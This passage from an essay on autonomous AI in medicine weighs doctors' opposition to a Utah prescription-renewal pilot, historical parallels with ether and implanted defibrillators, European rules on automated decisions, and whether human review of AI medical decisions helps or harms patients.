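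But not every AI system threatens doctors' income. Stanford Law School's Michelle Mello notes that doctors aren't paid for renewing prescriptions when patients ask by email, and that the requests add to an already heavy workload. Fear of losing income therefore does not fully explain the Utah licensing board's opposition. Some prominent doctors, including Emanuel and Wachter, also support autonomous AI, though doctors who invest in or advise AI companies would have their own interest in supporting it.

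Doctors' demands can help explain their opposition. Associations of physicians and pharmacists responded to the Utah pilot by saying that AI "should NOT be making care decisions", a position that no safety trial could change. The American College of Physicians, however, asked for independent evidence, which a company could supply. Doctors' own behavior may be more informative than their demands. The Boston physician Jacob Bigelow let his daughter take ether in 1846, and doctors who let an AI system manage their own families' prescriptions would be endorsing it in a similar way.

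### Who makes the decision

Surgeons chose which patients to put to sleep with ether, and a patient could argue with the surgeon or blame him afterwards. An autonomous AI system makes the choice itself. This mainly weakens recourse, because the patient has nobody to question about the reasoning and a medical board has no individual to discipline.

European law already reflects this difference by giving people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Holm and colleagues cite official guidance that this right covers access to health services and that the human involved in making a decision must have the authority to change it.

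Some medical devices act without a person approving each action. Since 1980, surgeons have implanted defibrillators that detect a dangerous heart rhythm and deliver a shock automatically. But the patient agrees to the device beforehand, and doctors set the conditions under which it acts. A modern AI system, by contrast, may weigh a patient's details in ways that no doctor chose or can explain.

Doctors who use advisory AI can also have less control over decisions than they appear to. Holm and colleagues imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department whose hospital tells her to use an AI system that outperforms the average specialist. The system gives one diagnosis a 76 percent probability, she starts the recommended treatment, and the patient turns out to have something else. She officially made the decision, but she had little time or reason to overrule the system, so for her patient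 the difference between advisory and autonomous AI may be mostly legal.

Adding a human reviewer could even make care worse. Ezekiel Emanuel thinks oversight may reduce performance as AI becomes more accurate (Southwick, 2026), presumably because reviewers will sometimes overturn correct decisions. If he is right, having a doctor check every decision could harm the patients who want it. Letting patients request a review or claim compensation afterwards would avoid most of that harm, because the system's other decisions would stand.
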